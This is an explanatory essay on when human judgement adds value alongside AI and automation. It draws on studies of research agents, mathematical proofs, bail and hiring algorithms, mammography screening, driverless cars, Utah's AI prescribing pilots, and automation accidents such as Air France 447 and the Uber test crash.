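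The 46% average combines very different results for different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These separate figures are more useful than the average to a laboratory deciding what to automate. It could delegate by type of task, leaving most monitoring to agents while keeping engineers closely involved in the serving code. Even for monitoring, a person or another system has to detect the roughly one in five cases where the agent fails, and this checking reduces the savings.

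These percentages also depend on which tasks the researchers hand over. If they learn which tasks suit agents and stop assigning the rest, the success rate rises even if the agents haven't improved. The rate understates improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar problem with statistics on how long a task AI can complete in ordinary use. Those statistics partly reflect the user's contribution, since the user picks suitable tasks, corrects the output and solves some steps.

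People still stepped in often on longer tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, covering January to July, reports that success rates generally rose, but that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If all of those tasks would otherwise have failed, removing the human would have cut the number of successes by more than half. That is an upper bound, because some agents might have recovered by themselves and a researcher may have stepped in just to save time.

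A short human intervention can save a lot of money when agents are expensive to run. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use agents costing up to $23,000 a day. If an agent is pursuing the wrong idea at even a small fraction of that cost, a researcher who notices after ten minutes saves far more than those ten minutes are worth. This reason for steering doesn't apply to a single cheap answer, because running the AI again costs almost nothing.

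People also decide what the agents work on. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that little of the agents' activity was high-level planning and most was coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and similar work. OpenAI's current division of work could reflect habit as much as ability. To find out whether researchers choose better projects than agents would, OpenAI would have to let agents choose some projects and compare the results.

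### Who does what in mathematics

Mathematics is useful for studying the human role because the work has fairly distinct parts: choosing a problem, finding a strategy, carrying it out, checking the proof and explaining it. AI has taken over some of these parts sooner than others.

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on eight problems from statistical research. They found that the models were much better at carrying out a strategy than at choosing one. The models eventually solved four of the problems, but for three of these they failed when given only the problem statement and succeeded after receiving a few sentences of guidance or a reference to the right method. On problems requiring long chains of reasoning, the models sometimes added convenient assumptions or proved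 something slightly different from what the researchers asked for.

On those three problems, the team did better than the AI alone, and the person contributed a small amount of expert strategy. But a second attempt without a hint might have solved some of the problems, as with Upwork's jobs. The researchers also chose the eight problems to illustrate four successes and four failures, so the study doesn't show how often the models need help. In the fourth success, the models needed no hint to calculate how much a common estimate in genetics varies from sample to sample. They reached the formula that two of the researchers had published, but derived it in a different way.

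In the largest mathematical project so far, people directed the work and software checked it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

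People chose the theorem, and mathematicians had already supplied the overall strategy in the published proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors, eight of them credited for mathematics, and show the initial plan they gave the agents. Lean did the checking, which would have taken human experts years. People still have to confirm that the definitions and final statement in Lean mean what mathematicians intend, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

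The agents had to do more than translate, because the published proof contained errors. Most were minor, but Axiom counts 34 that needed real attention. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, the most serious was a false claim in a 1986 proof of one major step. Axiom worked on the repair with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. It used a theory Solomon had developed in 1976 and required proving a new theorem. Experts who knew the old literature could point to the right tools, much like the hints in the statistics problems. But Axiom did not run the agents without the experts' help, so nobody knows whether the agents would have found a repair alone.

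Earlier in the year, a team led from Tsinghua University had worked towards the same goal with a system called FormaTheoria. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that it formalised four important theorems from the classification in about seven months. Whenever the system found something doubtful, it stopped and passed the question to a person. One of the four, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalise. Axiom finished the whole classification in less than a month, but the projects differed in models, computing power and staff, so the difference in speed is only weak evidence about which way of involving people is better.

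One person can sometimes direct a very large project. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes how dozens of agents, working under a single researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The company published the proof in September 2026. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the agents did not have to discover why it was true. The researcher and the earlier mathematicians supplied the goal and the main ideas, and the agents supplied nearly all the labour.

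In another case, the AI supplied the central idea. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published faster methods for two well-known problems: determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, called 3SUM, and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had long assumed that the time needed could not grow much more slowly than *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, or *n*³ for a network of *n* points. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two experts then simplified and strengthened it.

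The model had already found the strategy and carried it out, which Sun and colleagues' models often could not do without a hint a few months earlier. The result was therefore correct without the experts, but they still improved it. In this case a human-AI team did better than the AI alone, although another run of the model might have found the same improvements.

A score for correct answers would also leave out the value of simplifying a proof. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by only about 1%, before counting any extra work the new method requires. The result matters because many other arguments in computer science relied on the old assumptions. Researchers now have to work out which of those arguments still hold, which is much easier with a proof they can follow.

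## Records of systems in service

Most experiments stop once someone has made a decision. Courts, employers, hospitals and taxi fleets have records of what happened next, such as whether a defendant came back to court or how many people a car injured. These records cover many more cases than a laboratory can, and the stakes are real. But most were not designed as tests, so the people and the machines have often dealt with different cases, and some outcomes remain unknown.

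### Outcomes nobody sees

In many US courts, judges see a risk score before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A formula calculates the score from facts such as age and criminal record, and the judge can override the recommendation that comes with it. Any difference between the team's results and those of the algorithm alone comes from these overrides.

The court's records don't show this effect directly, because nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score and the algorithm recommends releasing them all. The judge releases 60, of whom six miss their court date, and jails the other 40 because of something that came up in the hearing. If 20 of those 40 would have missed court, the judge noticed something important that the algorithm lacked, but if only four would have, the jailed defendants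 were no riskier than the rest. The records would look the same in both cases. Employers have the same problem, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided this problem in New York City by using differences in how strict judges were. Cases there reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Say a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers started with the 90 released by the lenient judge and had an algorithm choose the riskiest ten to jail as well. The records cover how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judge had released them all. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail.

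*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. In New York, the main measure of crime was failure to appear in court. The 2018 journal version adds that every category of crime would fall, including violent crime, and that racial disparities could fall at the same time.

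To find out where the judges went wrong, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges treat noise as signal. Unlike the algorithm, a judge sees the defendant in person, but what the judge learns from this seems to make the decision worse on average.

The judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, so these figures don't show how well a judge and the algorithm would do together.

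### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who did see an algorithm's score. The data cover pretrial decisions in one US city from October 2016 on, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers compared misconduct among the people each judge released with the misconduct that would have occurred if the judge had followed the algorithm and released the same share of defendants. They kept the release rate equal because a judge who jails more people will see less misconduct, even if the judge chooses badly whom to jail. As in New York, the method relies on differences between judges who see similar defendants.

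*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges were no more accurate than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

A court could in principle do better than full automation by letting only those judges override. It would have to identify them first, and some judges will look good on past cases through luck, as the best members of the Winter Survival groups did. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which researchers gave a machine-learning model information that the algorithm had not used. The model became better at predicting the decisions of the judges who outperformed the algorithm, and worse at predicting those of the others.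 The better judges seem to pick out the parts of the extra information that matter. These are probably the same judges that Angelova and colleagues studied, in which case the successful tenth is only about six people.

Pressuring judges to follow the algorithm doesn't seem to help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. If the judges' usual overrides had been mere mistakes, misconduct should have fallen when they made fewer of them. Perhaps it didn't because the judges deferred only on recommendations to jail, and only for a short time.

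Randomising is the most direct way to avoid the selection problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a real-world randomised trial of giving judges a risk score, which its researchers believe was the first of its kind. The score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to how defendants behaved. A later analysis of the same trial found that the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and that the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. This contradicts the pattern in the other two studies. The trial took place in one Wisconsin county, where the judge may have been unusually good or the score unusually poor. Even so, it shows that an algorithm's advantage in one court may not carry over to another.

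### What else overrides do

Average misconduct rates do not show who gains and who loses when judges override risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resist these scores, describes how Kentucky introduced one to reform bail. Judges ignored its recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the number of people released did not rise. In Virginia, by contrast, strictly following a score would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented some of that increase by departing from it.

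Judges may also have goals that the formula leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives several reasons for keeping the power to override, including errors in the data, unusual cases and unrecorded facts that are morally relevant. A judge who releases a single parent may know that the risk is high and accept it for the children's sake. In a study that measures only misconduct, this counts as a mistake. This argument can't justify most of the overrides in Angelova and colleagues' study if judges made them to prevent misconduct, but the records do not show why a judge disagreed with the formula.

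People are better at catching an algorithm's errors when the score plainly conflicts with what they can see. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied child-abuse hotline staff who use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to show the wrong score, and staff followed the tool less often in those cases. The researchers could identify the wrong scores without knowing what later happened to the child, so missing outcome data did not affect the comparison.

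This is good evidence that a person can protect against a malfunction. It is weaker evidence that a person can catch the ordinary errors of a working algorithm, where the score correctly reflects the file but the prediction still turns out wrong. An organisation could therefore let staff stop a case when the data look faulty, but not let them overrule a score just because they disagree with it.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

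*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

The researchers measured how long people stayed in the job, which matters to firms because replacing staff is expensive. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You* reports that hires stayed 15% longer when managers used the test than when they chose without it. To see whether the managers added anything to the test, the researchers counted how often each one passed over a green applicant for a yellow or a yellow for a red. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, which suggests that the exceptions were not based on anything useful the managers had noticed.

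Managers who make many exceptions may also run workplaces that people want to leave, so the researchers also looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over but the firm hired later. They stayed longer than the yellow applicants whom the manager had chosen over them. This comparison supplies some of the missing outcomes, though applicants who were still available later may differ from those who had found work elsewhere.

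The result applies to jobs where staff turnover is the main concern. Choosing a surgeon or research director is a different problem because the employer cares more about what the person achieves than how long they stay, and has too few past hires to build a reliable test.

The bail and hiring studies all concern simple algorithms from before 2025, which turn a limited set of facts into a score. Research on courts has been slow to study newer systems, and even *Man and machine*, from March 2026, draws on field studies of such scores. A current AI could read the police report and the hearing transcript, which would leave the judge less to add, so the six or so judges who beat the earlier algorithm might not outperform a current AI.

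### Mammograms

Breast screening has a large randomised trial, which courts mostly lack. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI.

The AI scored each mammogram in the second group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the AI's assessment while they read. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced their reading work by 44%. If every scan previously had two readings, a 44% reduction means about one in eight still did.

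The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The reader missed some that were visible on the scan, while others grew later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

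The 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in several headlines could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show only that AI was not worse by 20% or more, and they did. This is still valuable for a hospital short of radiologists, because the AI replaced the second reader on most scans without clearly worse results.

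Screening with AI also found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for double reading, and both cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Together with the number of interval cancers, these detection rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. That is about 75 or 80 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, though some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The AI group had fewer of the interval cancers that worry doctors most, such as invasive ones (75 against 89), but the researchers reported those counts only descriptively and did not test the differences statistically.

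The German PRAIM study was larger and closer to everyday practice. It covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, again with two readers for each scan. Radiologists could choose to use a system that marked scans it rated clearly normal and warned them if they were about to dismiss one it rated highly suspicious. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI and 5.7 when neither did, and about the same share of women in each group were called back for further tests.

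PRAIM did not assign scans at random, so the same problem arises as in the courts. If radiologists used the AI more often on scans that looked suspicious, that group would contain more cancers regardless of what the AI contributed. PRAIM adjusted for this statistically, but MASAI is more reliable evidence.

Neither study tested AI alone. In MASAI, a radiologist read even the scans with the lowest score, and in PRAIM, radiologists still read the scans that the AI had marked as normal. The studies show that one radiologist and an AI can match or beat two radiologists, but they do not show what the remaining radiologist adds.

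An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, estimated how many cancers different combinations of two radiologists and an AI would have caught. Each of the three assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women.

| Who reads the scan first | Cancers found |
| --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI and a radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, an increase of about 6%. A scan went forward if either the radiologist or the AI flagged it, so the radiologist could not overrule a correct warning from the AI at this stage.

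That rule also flags more healthy women, and radiologists then had to decide together which of the flagged women to call back. So even under "AI alone" in the table, radiologists decide every recall. The AI replaces them in clearing normal scans, which is the larger and duller part of the work. The study counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers found, so it can't show how many all three missed.

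A clinic that let the AI clear the lowest-scoring scans by itself would probably miss a few cancers that a radiologist would have caught, but it could use the time saved to have two people read the doubtful scans. Whether this would find more cancers overall depends on how many are among the lowest-scoring scans. To find out, a trial would have to leave those scans unread by radiologists, or at least keep a radiologist's reading from affecting the result.

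### Driverless cars

Driving is the clearest case of machines doing a skilled job in public, on a large scale, with no human operator present. It isn't expert work in the sense of medicine or law, since most adults can do it, but an error can kill. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance they had about 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three, where the company would have expected 58).

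The comparison depends on how one estimates how often human drivers would have crashed. Waymo divides the number of crashes reported to police in the same counties by the miles people drove there. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, but it doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries.

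The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published its own estimate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so the researchers read the reports and counted only the incidents that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

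| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | All police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | – |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo's crash rate is similar everywhere, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Much of the variation in improvement therefore comes from the benchmark. Waymo's and IIHS's results differ more in San Francisco than anywhere except Austin, where IIHS had little data. The two sources count different kinds of crash over different periods, so their results need not match. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's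 figure. But IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, because no other source exists.

The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat than this average driver. Waymo says it can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Remote staff can also guide Waymo's cars when the software can't settle on what to do, so even this service has some human support.

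### Cars with a human monitor

Drivers have also used partial automation for years. These systems keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, while the driver supervises and must be ready to take over at any moment. If a machine monitored by a human is safer than a human driving alone, cars with these systems should crash less often than cars without them.

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its president, David Harkey, compared the systems to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. The best data come from BMW and Nissan cars. According to *IIHS study says partial automation may not prevent crashes*, Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for rear-end crashes than those without. Adding partial automation brought no further benefit.

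Insurance claims are an imprecise measure because, as Work Truck points out, they don't record whether the system was on or the type of road, and they include many minor low-speed crashes that such systems could not prevent. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police crash records from 17 states, including only the types of crashes that partial automation should prevent.

This time Nissans with the system did have fewer crashes on motorways, but they also had fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom have used it. The system can't have prevented crashes while it was off, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains the difference. Perhaps careful drivers were more likely to pay for the system. Without the check on slow roads, the researchers could have attributed the motorway difference to the system.

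Emergency braking is also a human-machine team, but with the roles reversed. The person drives, and the machine monitors the road and intervenes only when a crash is close. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* also finds large benefits from automatic braking when backing up. A machine can monitor for years without a lapse and brake in a fraction of a second. People are badly suited to this job, partly because, according to IIHS, the monotony of supervising tires their attention and many drivers trust the technology too much.

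Better automation makes the monitor's job harder. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, one occurs about every 1.5 million miles. A professional who supervised 30,000 miles of driving a year would wait about 50 years for an injury crash to prevent, and might then be unable to prevent it. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and some of these will be another driver hitting a stopped taxi. A nervous monitor can also cause crashes by braking or swerving when the car was handling the situation well.

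This makes it plausible that removing the person is safer than keeping them as a monitor once the automation is good enough. The crash records don't prove it, because the two kinds of car differ in much more than who sits in the front seat:

- Waymo's figures cover city streets, while drivers use partial automation mostly on fast roads, where crashes per mile are usually rarer but more violent.
- A Waymo has expensive sensors and software built to handle every situation in its area. The BMWs and Nissans, some of them from as early as 2013, have systems that were never meant to drive alone.
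- Researchers compare Waymo with all human drivers, but compare a car with partial automation with the same model without it, which is a stricter test.

The useful comparison is between the same self-driving car with and without a person ready to take over, since one of those Nissans would clearly be more dangerous without its driver. IIHS had some of the data for this comparison. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that it judged serious enough to report, 64 happened without a driver and 25 while a person was supervising. But companies don't have to disclose how many miles they drive with a supervisor, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars. Even with the mileage, the comparison would be unfair to those cars, since companies tend to put a person on board where the software is new or the streets are unfamiliar.

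### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

Waymo tested its cars with people at the wheel before it removed them. Utah is trying something similar with prescriptions. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health assesses a patient's acne and can prescribe from a short list of skin treatments. Bruce reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

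The terms also put the legal risk on the company. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot runs for 12 months, the state does not endorse the product, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes. This gives Nolla a financial reason to look for the AI's mistakes beyond what the schedule requires.

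The number of cases in each stage determines what the reviewers can find. The table assumes that serious errors occur at random and that a reviewer recognises every one. The weekly sample could be any size, so the table assumes 20 cases.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 cases | In the first 500 | In a year of weekly samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
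| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the AI makes a serious error in one case out of 100, the state will almost certainly find out before the weekly samples begin. If the rate is one in 1,000, there will more likely than not be no serious errors among the first 500 patients. If none have appeared by then, the state can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about six in 1,000. That may be good enough for acne creams, where few mistakes do lasting damage, but not for chemotherapy.

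Weekly samples are better at detecting a change that affects many patients. Suppose a software update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, and the company has agreed to stop and investigate if reviewers find three errors within four weeks. The reviewers would have about a 77% chance of finding that many in the first four weeks after the update, and about a 5% chance of a false alarm in any four normal weeks. Sampling can limit how long a fault lasts, but by the end of those first four weeks, an AI writing 1,000 prescriptions a week would already have made about 160 more errors than before.

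A system that handles many kinds of case needs larger samples, because an error may be common for one drug and absent for the rest. Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, which has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026, covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients before the prescription goes out. That would be little more than one patient per drug on average. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says instead that they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then randomly check about 10% of prescriptions. Reviewing 250 renewals per class would be a far more demanding test.

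Doctors disagree with the state about whether such safeguards are enough. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state's AI office relies on comparisons between the system's decisions and those of supervising clinicians. Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported in these comparisons carried between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. Physicians were still overseeing the system at the time, so these results reflect the performance of the team. They are encouraging about how the AI would perform alone only to the extent that the comparisons include the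 errors physicians corrected.

In Nolla's first stage, too, a physician's corrections would be the best evidence of what the physician adds. If physicians changed three of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of changes could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A change isn't always an improvement, and because the patient receives only the physician's version, nobody learns how the AI's would have worked, just as nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. To find out, the company would have to let the AI's choice stand in a random selection of the safer disagreements, use the physician's in the rest, and follow both groups of patients.

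Random samples avoid one weakness of the court records. Every prescription has the same chance of review, so reviewers see the AI's ordinary work and not only the cases that somebody found suspicious. But a sample of prescriptions leaves out people the AI wrongly turned away. Reviewers also see the same photographs and answers that the AI received. If a patient forgot to mention an allergy, the prescription will look correct to the reviewer too, and the company will discover the mistake only if it asks patients afterwards how the treatment went.

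## Accidents, lost skill and the case for keeping human judgement

At 20 prescriptions a week, reviewers in Utah would probably need more than six years to see a serious error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Experiments are too short to catch such failures, and crash rates reveal little about how failures happen. Accident investigations reveal more because investigators can trace an event second by second. But they rarely write up flights on which a pilot dealt with the same fault and landed. Their reports can therefore show how people and machines fail together, but not whether the machine alone would fail less often.

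### The ironies of automation

People who want to keep a human involved often propose that the machine do the routine work and the person step in when something unusual happens. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains why this is so hard to do well. The paper is mainly about industrial plants run by computers. Engineers thought operators were unreliable, so they automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operators, who also had to watch the system and take over if it failed.

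Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output, but after a long time spent only monitoring, may overshoot in both directions as a beginner does. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Operators who have not been running the plant lack an up-to-date picture of its state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get one. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual when the operator's skills have declined.

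Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert people to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person monitoring it has no better standard to check those decisions against.

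Operators of the systems that fail least may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later operators would not have.

She still saw a role for operators, but her advice depends on how fast a failure develops. If it takes seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If the failure takes several minutes to develop, a well-practised person may be able to cope.

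### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, reconstructs the last four and a half minutes.

Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and switched off the protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain was resting, so two copilots were in charge. One of them pulled the nose up. The plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and within a minute was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The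 captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody recognised the stall before the plane hit the sea.

The original fault lasted only about a minute, after which every speed display was correct again. But it required the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot is normally in control, and neither copilot had trained for that. They had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and when they expected the warning. Bainbridge worried about skills that fade, whereas these pilots had never learned the skill they needed, but in both cases the gap goes unnoticed while the automation is working.

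The cockpit instruments also misled the crew. The displays showed no message that the airspeed readings had failed. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the data became valid and the alarm started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

The crew turned a one-minute instrument fault into a crash, but the autopilot had already disconnected, so without them nothing would have been flying the plane. A fully automated aircraft would need software that can fly safely without airspeed data. That looks feasible for this fault, because the emergency procedure mostly consists of holding a suitable nose angle and thrust, but engineers would also have to foresee every other fault that now makes the autopilot disconnect. Pilots had also coped with this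 fault before. According to the BEA, in the earlier cases known to the airline and the manufacturer, crews who lost their airspeed data had not strayed far from their flight path, even though they repeatedly failed to apply the procedure.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US report, gives the following sequence of events.

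| Time before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver would now see her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake |
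| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer away |

The software reclassified the woman several times and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It also could not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road she had looked away for 26.5 seconds straight. This was a clear breach of her duties, but the NTSB also calls it a typical effect of automation. Research in several fields shows that people detect failures less often when a system seldom fails. Uber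 had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second person in each car.

Having a person on board also affected how Uber designed the car. To avoid braking for false alarms, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, which gave the operator time to take over. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the car did not brake hard, even to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that a standard version of the same car might have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

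So the human monitor failed to prevent the harm, and Uber's reliance on her helped to justify a car that was worse at preventing it. A company that runs a car with nobody inside can't leave emergency braking to an operator. The crash therefore shows that the safety of a car with a monitor can be a poor guide to the safety of one designed to drive without a monitor. It doesn't show that Uber should have removed the operator, because this software was unfit to drive alone and operators may have prevented other crashes. After the crash Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring the operators' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

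### How much skill people lose

Accidents can't show how common lost skill is, because investigators look only at crews who got into trouble. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots had largely kept their ability to handle the controls. Flying by hand without computer guidance, they went off course on only one of 48 assigned routes during the approach to the airport area. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight and working out what was wrong.

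| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
| --- | --- |
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings are wrong | 15 of 16 |

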